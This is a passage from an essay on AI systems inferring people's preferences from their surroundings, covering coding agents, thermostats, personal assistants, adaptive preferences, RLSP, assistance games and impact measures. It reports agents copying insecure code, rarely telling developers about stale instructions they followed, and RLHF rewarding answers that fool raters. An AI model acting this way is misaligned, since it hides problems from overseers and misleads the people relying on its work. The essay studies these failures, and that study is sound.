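The same gap affects the training of language models, which learn partly from people's choices between two answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) compares each pair of answers to a treatment in a medical trial and sets out the conditions needed to predict people's choices between answers they haven't seen. One condition, *positivity*, is that every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. Another is that no hidden trait affects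 both what people see and what they like. Being a doctor would be such a trait if doctors asked more specialised questions than other people, received more technical answers and also preferred technical answers. A model trained on their choices could wrongly predict that everybody who asks a specialised question wants medical jargon.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three models on the choices of two groups of judges, one that cared about how helpful an answer was and one that cared about how harmless it was. In the training data, the first group saw only requests for help, and the second saw only attempts to get harmful answers. When the models predicted what each group would choose on the other group's questions, they were right just under 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their predictions improved as the training data included more cases in which judges saw the other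 group's questions.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that biases of this kind don't shrink as the data grow. Before an AI system is released, they would rather give it explicit principles than infer what people want from their behaviour. Principles may work well for broad questions of safety, but a system can't learn Alice's taste in videos from them. It has to learn that from her, and it will learn more if it records what she could have chosen as well as what she chose.

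### Conventions and faults in a codebase

A coding agent that adds a feature to a program first reads the existing code to see how the team names things, handles errors and writes tests. This is usually sensible, since a team that has written 200 functions in one style probably wants the next one in the same style. But a codebase also contains shortcuts that somebody took before a deadline and decisions by people who left years ago.

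Programmers sometimes admit to these faults and say they want to fix them, in comments such as "temporary hack, fix later". Researchers call this *self-admitted technical debt*, where technical debt means any choice that saves time now but makes later work harder. Aniket Potdar and Emad Shihab, who introduced the term in 2014, found such comments in between 2.4% and 31% of the files in four large open-source projects.

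This is only a rough guide to how much code its authors would change. It overstates the amount because a comment may refer to three lines in a file of a thousand, and understates it because people don't notice every fault or comment on every one they do notice. *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) reviews research in which between 42% and 84% of these admissions concern the design of the code. An agent looking for conventions is likely to copy such design faults.

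Potdar and Shihab also found that only 26% to 64% of the admitted debt was later removed. The rest is like Bob's messy room, except that the team has written down that it wants the mess fixed. An agent that took the surviving code as what the team wanted would be ignoring those comments. The comments are unusually useful evidence because people rarely record which parts of their surroundings they chose and which they put up with.

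Coding agents copy faults from existing code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The agents included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

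The effect was much smaller in the other experiment, where agents built a new web application in a folder that already contained finished, unrelated ones. When those applications had security flaws, the share of correct and secure results was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than when the folder was empty. Existing code may have more influence when it does nearly the same job as the code the agent has to write.

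When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their insecure choices, the agents attributed 76.5% of them to following other code in the project. When asked to review the same code for bugs, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. Like the children who could say that Cody couldn't reach the shelf, the agents often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. Telling them to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, and telling them to follow the existing style increased it.

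A model that repeats a bug may have learned it from its training data rather than copied it from the project. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes how GPT-3.5 reproduced a known bug when completing a piece of code, and suggests that models may memorise the faulty version of a program even when a corrected version exists.

An agent can imitate a project's faults and still fail to use the code that its developers built for reuse. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), a study of code changes that agents proposed, found that agents often ignored existing functions and wrote new ones that did the same thing. If both versions contain a bug, a developer may fix the original and miss the copy.

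Security flaws are an easy case for judging an agent, because hardly any developer wants them. A 600-line function or an odd folder layout is harder to judge, because it could be deliberate or accidental. No study appears to have tested whether coding agents can tell which features of a codebase its developers chose and which they inherited.

### Code that earlier agents wrote

The developers may not have written the code themselves. Sun and colleagues cite a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 68% used coding agents daily at work.

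The formula for Alice's blind shows how this weakens the evidence. Suppose a function handles errors in a certain way. If a developer wrote it, that is 9 to 1 evidence that the developer prefers that way. Now suppose there is a 75% chance that an agent wrote the function, and that agents handle errors this way half the time whatever the developer thinks. The evidence falls to 1.5 to 1. If the agent then copies the pattern into ten more functions, the next agent will find eleven examples that look like a firm convention, but the ten copies add no evidence about the developer.

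A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described how an agent avoids changing the existing structure "even when it wrote that structure itself". Such an agent treats its own earlier guess as a decision the team made.

Accepting an agent's code is weak evidence that a developer prefers it, because developers don't read everything they accept. In the same study, a practitioner said that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines and can now be 10,000 or 20,000. Accepting that much code is more like staying in the pension plan an employer picked than choosing one. Rewriting an agent's error handling by hand is much better evidence of what a developer prefers.

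Agents can be misled in a similar way by the files that many projects use to tell them how to work on the code, because these files go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that agents almost always ran an outdated test command from such a file and followed an outdated procedure in about two-thirds of runs, though they never used an outdated location for the code. In 130 of the 133 runs where an agent took an outdated path, it still reached the right place, usually by searching. But agents mentioned where the path had come from in only two of those runs, so the developers had little chance of learning that the file needed correcting. The next agent could then mistake the uncorrected file for what the team wanted.

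### Thermostats that learn from whoever turns the dial

The Nest, a learning thermostat that went on sale in 2011, built a heating schedule from the times when people adjusted it. In a study published in 2013, Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with one, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants liked the device overall but found its learning less useful than they had expected, partly because it couldn't infer the intentions behind their actions.

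If Bob turns up the heating on a Tuesday because he has flu, a thermostat that learns from the dial may warm the flat every Tuesday. The dial also doesn't show who turned it. If Bob worked at home and adjusted the temperature four times as often as Alice, a schedule that gave every adjustment equal weight would mostly reflect Bob's preferences, even if they had agreed to share the decision equally.

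Once the thermostat has a schedule, it also produces the state it learns from. If Alice leaves the dial alone for a week, she may be comfortable, or she may have put on a jumper. A thermostat that treated her inaction as approval would become more confident in a temperature it had set itself. Adjustments are better evidence, as they were with pensions and shares, but the thermostat still has to identify who made them. No study appears to have measured how often learning thermostats attribute one occupant's preference to another.

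### Assistants that read files and mail

*MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by giving them a simulated user's bank transactions, calendar, email, travel bookings and work chats. Its developers built it in response to the arrival of products such as OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. They argue that a personal assistant should be able to find out which restaurant the user orders from every Friday, as well as place the delivery order.

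*AdaptArena* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt to individual users on the web. The researchers gave GPT-5 a summary of what an agent had thought and done across all of one user's tasks, and asked it to infer the user's preferences. Across ten invented users, it recovered an average of 52% of the preferences in their written profiles. Stronger models have appeared since, so the share would probably be higher today. The figure accounts for preferences GPT-5 missed but not for any false ones it added, which may matter more to a user whose agent acts on them.

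Some preferences leave no trace, so an agent can learn them only by asking. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, separates these from preferences that the agent can infer from the user's history. It also scores whether the agent's questions were necessary. Earlier tests usually covered one kind or the other. PersonalWAB and Persona2Web, for example, leave out only details that the agent can find in the user's history.

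This distinction still doesn't account for things that are in the history for reasons other than preference. Suppose Alice has ordered from the same Thai restaurant on each of the last 20 Fridays. She may have picked it from 30 that deliver to her, or it may be the only one still open when she finishes work. An agent that orders from it again next Friday will do well either way. But if Alice takes a Friday off and asks for "something I'd really like", the right choice depends on which explanation is true, and her bank statements and emails may not include the opening hours of the other 29.

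A test that scores an agent against a written list of preferences can't show whether the agent recognizes habits that don't reflect a preference, unless the user's history includes some. No study appears to have measured how often personal agents mistake such habits, or things done by a flatmate, an employer or another program, for what the user wants.

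## Conditions nobody chose and preferences that adapt to them

Shah and colleagues say their method would miss some preferences, such as people's preference for air that contains oxygen. The atmosphere satisfies this preference "in spite of" what people do, so an algorithm that looks for signs of human effort would not infer it. Shah and colleagues think this limitation hardly matters for household robots but could become important for more capable AI systems.

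Oxygen would get a weight of zero, like the lorries under Alice's window, and a system that interpreted this as indifference could do great harm. If an industrial process uses up oxygen and makes something with a weight of 0.01, a system that maximises the inferred score will run the process for as long as it can. The system should instead keep the estimate it had before it observed the surroundings, and any estimate informed by basic biology should reflect how much people need oxygen.

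The inference could also produce a preference that nobody has. Human activity has raised the level of carbon dioxide as a by-product of things people want, such as heating and travel, and no single person controls the total. An observer who assumes that people want whatever their actions produce may still conclude that they want more carbon dioxide. Suppose that each of a million people gains 1 point from driving, and that the fumes from each person's driving take 0.00001 points from everybody. Each is better off driving whatever the others do, yet if they all drive, each gains 1 point and loses 10. RLSP would treat them as one person who controls all million cars. That person would keep driving only if the loss from the fumes were smaller than the gain from driving, so the algorithm would infer a loss of under 1 point each, less than a tenth of the true loss.

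### People fitted to their surroundings

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out early in the work on RLSP that evolution has adapted people to their environment, even where they have not changed it to suit themselves. A state that nobody controlled can therefore match what people want without the match being a coincidence.

Biologists recognise that organisms can adapt to their surroundings or change their surroundings to suit themselves. Prairie dogs that face extreme temperatures could evolve to tolerate them, or they could dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Changing the surroundings is called *niche construction*. *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) compares it with people changing their wants to suit the world. The optimisation assumption applies only when the surroundings have been changed,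 as with the tunnels. Human lungs evolved to suit the air, so an agent has a reason to leave the air alone even if nobody arranged it.

It is less clear how far this argument extends. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) consider people who object to both raising and lowering some quantity, such as average human intelligence. The present level is unlikely to be the best one by chance, so these people should explain why it is. Evolution could be the reason, but according to *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Bostrom and Ord doubt that traits that evolved long ago are still well suited to life today.

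Oxygen passes the test easily. It makes up about 21% of the air, and people would faint with much less of it, while fires would spread dangerously with much more. Bodies still need it as they always have, so the doubt about outdated traits doesn't apply. But evolution favours whatever helps a species reproduce, which may differ from what its members like. People evolved alongside mosquitoes, for example, but would like to be rid of them. Evolution has also had no time to adapt people to recent conditions, such as the colour a landlord painted the walls. The argument is therefore strongest for stable conditions that human bodies depend on, and gives little evidence of what people prefer among the contents of a flat.

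### Wanting what one can have

People also adapt to their surroundings within a single lifetime. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form because of what is and isn't available to them. In *Sour grapes* (1982), he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, but a utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants would say he loses nothing by going without them.

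The preface to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes two problems for the view that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so the view would give no guidance on which to choose. Satisfying an adapted preference also doesn't seem good enough, because the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes.

This complicates the case of Alice, whose lease forbids cats. Photographs of her flat could not show whether she wanted one. Suppose she wanted a cat when she moved in, but after ten years she sincerely says she isn't a cat person. We can now learn what she prefers by asking her, but her answer doesn't settle whether she would be happier with a cat.

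Her answer may not reflect an adaptive preference. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) distinguishes a changed preference from a choice between packages. If Alice would rather have this flat without a cat than a worse flat with one, she has only chosen the package she prefers, and may like cats as much as ever. Her preference is adaptive if she would now refuse a cat even in a flat that allowed them, and if she came to feel this way because of the lease. Offering her such a flat would test the first condition but not the second, which depends on her history.

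The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use adaptation to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to expect little and be content with it. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about safely. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation can leave people feeling better than their objective circumstances warrant, and that Elster was concerned with one kind, in which a person rejects a wish they can't fulfil. A capability theorist assessing a bathroom without a grab rail would ask whether its owner can wash safely, even if the owner had no complaints.

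An agent that finds people content with conditions they never controlled has evidence of what they prefer, but weaker evidence of what is good for them.

### In defence of adapted preferences

Everybody's options are limited, so if adaptation alone discredited a preference, few preferences would be credible. Pettigrew describes a teenager who most wants to be a composer. She learns that she lacks the talent but could be a very good philosopher, and comes to prefer philosophy. It would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really want to do philosophy.

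Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, including ones that other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes. He distinguishes good ones from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He admits that it is hard to say what kind of reflection is enough. People can endorse irrational things, and requiring them to know everything about the alternatives would ask too much.

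Bruckner also points out that the usual version of the fable conflates two cases. In one, the fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, and tasting them would correct him. In the other, he no longer likes grapes like these, however sweet they are, and isn't mistaken about them.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, judges a preference by whether the person could know why they have it. If Alice deliberately takes up gardening because she can't have a cat, she knows the reason and has decided for herself. If she persuades herself that cats are dirty, she must remain unaware that the lease is the reason, since she would probably stop believing it if she found out. Colburn holds that hidden influences of this kind undermine a person's autonomy. Forming a preference unconsciously isn't enough to do so, because hunger forms that way too. A visitor could not apply Colburn's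 test or Bruckner's by looking round the flat, because it would have no cat in either case.

People may endorse a preference because they have adapted to their conditions. Pettigrew cites the philosopher Serene Khader's case of a woman in a very patriarchal society who eats too little to stay healthy so that her husband and children can have more, though there is plenty for everyone. She values the sacrifice and defends it. David Enoch argues that choices like hers are not fully autonomous, even if she endorses them, because injustice shaped the preferences behind them. He thinks this weakens the usual objection to interfering with people's choices.

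Pettigrew replies with the example of a gay man in a homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't overcome the oppression by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists and eventually comes to value working with them for its own sake. Injustice shaped this preference too, yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices lack autonomy. He also thinks that Enoch's criterion may be circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are adaptive in the bad way, but the criterion makes that depend on whether the society is unjust.

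Khader warns against simply overriding the preferences of deprived people. A preference that looks distorted may be a sensible response to bad options, and she wants outsiders to work out improvements with the people concerned. In the woman's society, women who refuse to make the sacrifice suffer serious consequences, so a well-meaning guest who filled her plate might get her into trouble. The warning is convincing as a limit on what others may do to the woman, but it doesn't make her contentment good evidence that she is eating enough.

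### Keeping things because they exist

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. This gives a reason to preserve things without having to work out who wanted them. In a passage quoted by Nebel (2021) in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Cohen says that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. If a tree has value in itself, the argument gives as much reason to preserve an oak that seeded itself as one that Alice planted. But it applies only to things of value, so it gives no reason to preserve the dust on her vase.

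Cohen's two further reasons for the bias were that people have personal connections to particular things, and that some things should be accepted as given because wanting mastery over everything is a repugnant attitude. For most questions an observer asks about a room, the occupant's lack of control is a gap in the evidence, but Cohen's second reason implies that people would sometimes do well not to seek control at all. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives an everyday version of this argument, in which someone who is always looking for a better spouse is likely to be less happy than someone content with the one they have.

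Some critics suspect that the intuition about the statue is just a preference for the status quo, similar to that of the investors who kept shares they had won in a lottery. Cohen can reply that he never claimed existing things were the best possible, and that he accepts losing some value by keeping them. This reply answers the reversal test, but it doesn't show that the intuition is reliable.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the bias as a rule:

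replace the old thing only if (value of the new − value of the old) > bias towards the old

Suppose a statue is worth 10 points and the bias towards any existing statue is 3 points. The owner should keep it rather than replace it with one worth 12, but should replace it with one worth 14. Now suppose the owner wrongly replaces it with the one worth 12. The new statue then has its own 3 points of protection, so the owner should no longer replace it with the one worth 14. Bader points out that there is then no mistake left to correct.

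Nebel raises a related problem about restoring things. If an Oxford college that Cohen loved had just changed beyond recognition, Cohen would surely want to change it back, but his principle favours whatever exists now, provided it has some value. The principle also seems to require preserving sandcastles for ever.

Rival accounts avoid some of these problems by appealing to people's attachments and the history of things. Samuel Scheffler holds that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we in fact value. Quigley extends this to things of no special value that people have grown attached to, and thinks that the reason to restore a lost thing fades with time. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that the historical significance of things could explain many of Cohen's examples. These accounts would give a reason to preserve a mug that Alice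 won in a raffle and came to love, but an observer would have to know about her attachment and couldn't infer it from the mug alone.

Cohen's argument is harder to apply when the existing state harms someone. Suppose a house has a beautiful old staircase that one resident can no longer climb safely, and a lift would fit only in its place. The argument gives a reason to keep the staircase, but the bias is limited, so a large enough benefit to the resident outweighs it. It is unclear how large that benefit must be. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen declined to say how far people should act on this truth when it conflicts with other truths. A bias strong enough to leave the resident at risk of falling would be hard to defend.

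If the harmful thing has no value of its own, like mould on a bedroom wall, Cohen gives no reason to keep it. Bader asks whether there should be a matching bias against bad things that exist, and shows that this would be disastrous. Suppose a situation is worth minus 10 points, and an extra 3 points count against it because it exists. Replacing it with one worth minus 12 would look like an improvement, since minus 12 is better than minus 13. The new situation would then count as minus 15, so one worth minus 14 would look better. After ten such replacements, the situation would be worth minus 30.

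In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson defends an appreciative attitude to the world as it is, but says people should reject its evils for the sake of the good. The underfed woman's family dinners may well be worth preserving on these grounds, but her small portions are not.

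## How an agent should act on doubtful evidence

Suppose a robot is clearing Alice's hall and finds a stack of old magazines. From what it knows of the flat, it is 70% sure that she wants them kept. If she doesn't, throwing them out frees space worth 10 points to her. If she does, throwing them out loses her 40 points, because she can't replace them.

The robot can throw the magazines out, leave them or ask. Leaving them is worth zero. Throwing them out is worth

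0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 40 = −25

If the robot asks, it will throw out the stack only if Alice agrees, so asking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points minus the trouble the question causes her. The robot should therefore ask if that trouble is less than 3 points, and otherwise leave the stack alone.

Now suppose the robot can put the magazines in the cellar. This clears the hall just as well, and if Alice wants them back, she loses only 2 points. Moving them is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points, so it is better than leaving them, even though she probably wants them where they are. Asking her first is better than moving them only if asking loses fewer than 1.4 points.

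In general, asking beats leaving when its price is less than the chance that a change is right times the gain. It beats changing when its price is less than the chance that a change is wrong times the loss. The table applies these two rules, with the gain fixed at 10:

| Loss from a wrong change | Price of asking | Chance that she wants it kept: change below | Ask between | Leave above | Best action at 70% |
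|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% and 90% | 90% | Ask |
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 12.5% and 50% | 50% | Leave |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% and 90% | 90% | Ask |
| 2 | 2 | 83% | Never | 83% | Change |

The same 70% confidence can justify any of the three actions. In the first row, the robot should ask Alice both when it is 10% sure and when it is 85% sure, so careful inference about the magazines would not change what it does. Finding a cellar to store things in, or saving up twenty questions for one conversation after dinner, may help Alice more than a better estimate would.

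These figures assume that Alice notices a wrong change in time to reverse it. If there is a 10% chance that she doesn't and loses the full 40 points, the average loss from a wrong change rises from 2 to 5.8, and moving the magazines is worth about −1.1. Moving them to the cellar is worthwhile only if she notices in time at least 94% of the time, so the robot should tell her where it put them.

They also assume that Alice's answer is right, but busy people sometimes say yes to end a conversation. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth −0.1 when the robot throws the magazines out whenever she agrees, and about 2.6 when it moves them to the cellar instead. Both values leave out the burden of asking. A robot that can't rely on the answers therefore still needs reversible actions.

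An agent needs to do more than spot vague requests to know when to ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, office agents also caused side effects on some unambiguous tasks, where an agent that asked only about unclear instructions would not have asked.

### Adding the room to the instructions

RLSP produces a reward function rather than a probability for each object, so Shah and colleagues needed a way to combine it with what Alice had asked for. They added the two:

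final reward = inferred reward + λ × instructed reward

The number λ sets how much the instruction counts. The instruction usually conflicts with the inferred reward, which is biased towards keeping the house as it is, because chores, as Shah and Krasheninnikov put it, are ways in which we want our house to be different from how it is.

Suppose Alice asks for the dishes to be washed. The instruction gives the robot 6 points for an empty sink and 2 for the time it would save by walking through the vase. From the room, the robot infers that breaking the vase loses 3 points. It also infers that emptying the sink loses 3, because the sink was full when it arrived. If the robot multiplies the instruction's points by λ, it will wash the dishes when 6λ is more than 3 and spare the vase when 2λ is less than 3. It will therefore do both for any λ between 0.5 and 1.5.

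But suppose the dishes have been in the sink for weeks because Alice is busy with her job, which the robot's model leaves out. The robot might infer that emptying the sink loses 12 points. It will then wash the dishes only if λ is above 2, but at that setting it also breaks the vase, so no value of λ gives Alice both clean dishes and an intact vase.

Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gave a more general reason for the bias in a forum post, which CHAI announced in *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019). He argued that a robot can't do better than people did unless it has a good model of their mistakes, so it should mostly leave things as they are. He did not intend anyone to build a robot that simply maximised the inferred reward.

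Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction as the robot's initial guess about Alice's preferences, then adjusting the guess to fit the room. They point out that this initial guess is predictably wrong, although the method looks more principled. The guess implies that Alice has been acting on something close to her instruction all along, but she probably gives the instruction because she wants something to change. In their tests, the two methods did about equally well, with some evidence that adding was slightly more robust. Adding also works when the instruction and the inference describe the world with different features.

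A more promising suggestion in the same paper is to divide the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and the standing conditions she observed while doing it. In the original example, she was walking to a black door and avoiding the vase on the way. The robot should forget about the black door, keep the rule about the vase and add its own instruction:

final reward = standing conditions + λ × instructed reward

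To separate the two, Shah and colleagues propose modelling Alice as pursuing several goals in turn, or modelling the room as shaped by several people with different goals. Whatever stays the same across goals is a standing condition. Alice's sink fills and empties while her vase stays whole, so a robot that had watched for a month could drop the 12 points for the dishes and keep the 3 for the vase.

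Shah and colleagues did not test this, and it has a weakness where people lack control over their surroundings. The flats in a building may all have intact vases, but they all have dust too. A robot that didn't know dust settles by itself could conclude that all the residents keep it there on purpose, and protect it. It could misread Bob's mess in the same way if he has been too busy to tidy up, whatever else he was doing.

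### Treating the room as a starting guess

If the robot adds a fixed inferred reward to its instructions, nothing Alice does afterwards can correct the inference. In his dissertation, Shah instead uses the room to form a *prior*, the robot's initial belief about what Alice wants, and updates it as the robot interacts with her.

Suppose the robot leaves the magazines alone for a week and sees Alice throw one away. Say she would do this in a given week with probability 0.3 if she wanted the stack gone and 0.05 if she wanted it kept. The chance that she wants it kept falls from 70% to 28%. Throwing out the rest still has an expected value of −4, because a mistake would be so bad. If she throws away another the next week, the chance falls to 6%, and the expected value rises to about 7. By waiting two weeks, the robot has learned enough to act without troubling her, though the hall has stayed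 cluttered in the meantime.

The framework behind this is the *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* sets out the formal version. At the start, chance selects the *reward parameters*, which encode what the person wants. At each step, the person and the assistant both act, the state changes, and both receive the same reward. The person can base each action on the state and the parameters, but the assistant has only the history of states and actions. Together they try to maximise

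the expected sum of discount^(t − 1) × reward(state, person's action, assistant's action; parameters)

over the steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Alan Fern and colleagues described assistance games in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed them in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the plan these games were meant to improve on, in which a developer would infer human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the result. Any error in the inferred values would be permanent. In an assistance game, the assistant never receives a finished reward function to maximise, so it always has a reason to keep learning.

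Its score also depends on what Alice wants rather than on whether she approves. Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* argues that this can reward answers that fool the raters and discourages clarifying questions, because raters judge a single reply. In an assistance game, the agent needs no separate rule about asking, because a question is worth asking whenever the answer improves later actions enough to outweigh the delay.

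*AssistanceZero* tested the idea in Minecraft, where the assistant gained a point for each correct block it placed or removed and lost one for each mistake. There were more than 10^400 possible houses. With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned that placing or removing blocks loses points. A household robot trained with heavy penalties for mistakes might similarly learn to leave everything where it is.

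The paper's assistant learns to predict the person's actions and the rewards separately, then plans using those predictions. A simulated builder working alone completed 71% of the house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, with the builder placing or breaking 158 blocks and the assistant building 27% of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

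That correction is useful because players in the game could break any block they disliked. In a flat, Alice may leave a robot's mistake alone because she can't reach it or doesn't have time. If the robot took her silence for agreement, it would again be inferring her preferences from a state she didn't control. *AssistanceZero* stresses that the assistant's inferences depend on its model of the person. That model therefore has to include what she can't do.

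An assistant can also interfere with how people find out what they want. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes a proof that a robot that ignores the user's own learning may prevent that learning, with bad results even in the long run. For example, Bob was still trying out his coffee machine when a robot found it on setting 3. If the robot makes his coffee on setting 3 every morning, he and the robot may never discover that he prefers setting 2.

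*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In these games, the person sees a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which sees only the person's actions. The paper measures *assistance regret*, the gap between what the assistant and the person achieved together and what they could have achieved with the best joint policy in hindsight. This standard is stricter than matching what the person managed alone, because it counts help the person could have received but didn't.

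### Limiting change without a theory of the user

Another approach is to limit how much the robot can change, whatever Alice wants. Researchers call a penalty for this an *impact measure*.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, one of the penalties in the gridworld tests, in 2018. In the simplest version, a state counts as 1 if the robot can reach it and 0 if it can't:

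penalty = the average, over all states, of any loss in reachability compared with doing nothing

Suppose a room has a vase that is intact or broken and a window that is open or shut, which makes four states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact but only two after breaking it, so the penalty for breaking it is 0.5. Opening the window has no penalty because the robot can shut it again.

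*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner proposed the same year, considers goals instead of states. The designer gives the robot some additional goals, which need not be Alice's, and the robot loses points for changing how well it could achieve them:

penalty = the average, over the additional goals, of the size of the change in what the robot could achieve, compared with doing nothing

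If one of these goals were to arrange magazines by date, the robot would incur a penalty for throwing out the stack, because that would make the goal impossible. It would also incur a penalty for becoming more able to achieve the goals, so it would have a reason not to collect the keys to every flat in the building.

Under either measure, the robot would prefer the cellar to the bin without estimating the chance that Alice wants the magazines. The main objection is that such penalties also discourage permanent changes that people want, as the battery test showed for relative reachability. Cooking an egg, for example, is as irreversible as breaking a vase. In the forum post, Shah worried that any size of penalty would be either too small to prevent catastrophe or too large to let the robot do what people ask. Inferring preferences means giving up neutrality about what people value, but it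 can allow the robot to cook an egg while still forbidding it to break a vase.

Defenders of impact measures can reply that their neutrality makes them useful when the inference fails. In the simulations, relative reachability protected the distant vase that RLSP walked through. Shah's post explains that he did not try RLSP in the test environments designed for relative reachability because nobody had been acting in them, so their initial states contained no preferences to infer. He considers this a flaw in the tests, since real environments have a human history. But a robot will also encounter rooms that its user has only just moved into, where an impact penalty still works.

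Impact measures still require the robot to know something about Alice, because it has to judge which changes are reversible for her. A commenter on the post proposed that a robot should consider how hard it would be to put things back, so it might risk a cheap plastic vase if the storeroom held an identical one. The same commenter noticed two difficulties. A cluttered desk can look like a mess to everyone except its owner, who knows where everything is, so tidying it destroys an order the robot can't see. And an identical vase is no replacement if Alice's grandmother gave her the first one.

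*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests combining the approaches. The robot would start with a strong penalty, which would shrink as it gathered evidence about what people want. This suits a new robot in Alice's flat, which could leave her things alone at first and take on more as it learned. But if the robot wrongly believes Alice chose everything there, it will become more confident with each object it sees, and the penalty will fade as its mistakes accumulate. The penalty should shrink only with evidence that would have been different if the robot were wrong, such as Alice's corrections.

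### Whether the inference could prevent a catastrophe

Shah wrote in his post that RLSP was meant only to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about preferences without burdening people, not to prevent catastrophe. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, replied that he found the comparison with impact measures confusing, because he thought the main point of such measures was to prevent catastrophe. He asked which part of an AI that used RLSP would prevent it.

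Shah answered that it would depend more on the rest of the AI. If he had to answer, he would say RLSP would be part of a system that followed human norms and so did nothing too extreme, though RLSP wouldn't solve any of the theoretical problems with building such a system. He thought the observation about states was important, but added, "I don't have a story for how it leads to us solving AI safety."

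The magazine example supports his view. If a wrong change lost 40,000 points instead of 40, acting without asking would be worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong were below about one in 4,000. A room will rarely provide enough evidence for that much confidence, especially when the robot is unsure who arranged it. When losses could be this large, developers need limits on the robot's actions that hold even if the inferred preferences are wrong.

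Dai also asked whether it would be better to record many people for months and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Shah guessed that it would, because the recordings would contain far more data and because small errors in RLSP's model of the world lead to large errors in the reward. He thought an AI that maximised RLSP's reward might do less damage, since that reward tends to favour leaving things as they are, but he still expected both methods to give bad results.

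### Questions that separate the explanations

When a question is worth asking, the robot still has to decide what to ask. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to Alice wanting the magazines, based on two equally likely possibilities. Either Alice put them there, in which case the probability that she wants them is 90%, or the previous tenant left them, in which case it is 50%.

The robot could ask, "Did you put these here?" If its only alternative to leaving the magazines is throwing them out, the answer doesn't help with this decision, because leaving them is best at both 90% and 50%. If it can also use the cellar, it should leave them at 90% and move them at 50%, which is worth 2 points on average, 0.4 more than moving them without asking. The direct question, "Do you want these kept?", would improve on it by 1.4.

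Asking how an object got there is more useful when the answer also applies to other objects. If the previous tenant left the magazines, the rusty bicycle in the same corner probably isn't Alice's choice either. The answer may also rule out actions that simply asking Alice what she wants would not. If she says that the magazines belong to Bob, the robot learns that her permission isn't enough.

A robot could ask about features it is unsure of and, as Shah and colleagues suggest, about features it is sure of that conflict with the instruction. The second kind of question is easy to overlook because a robot that is confident Alice likes a full sink has no doubt to resolve.

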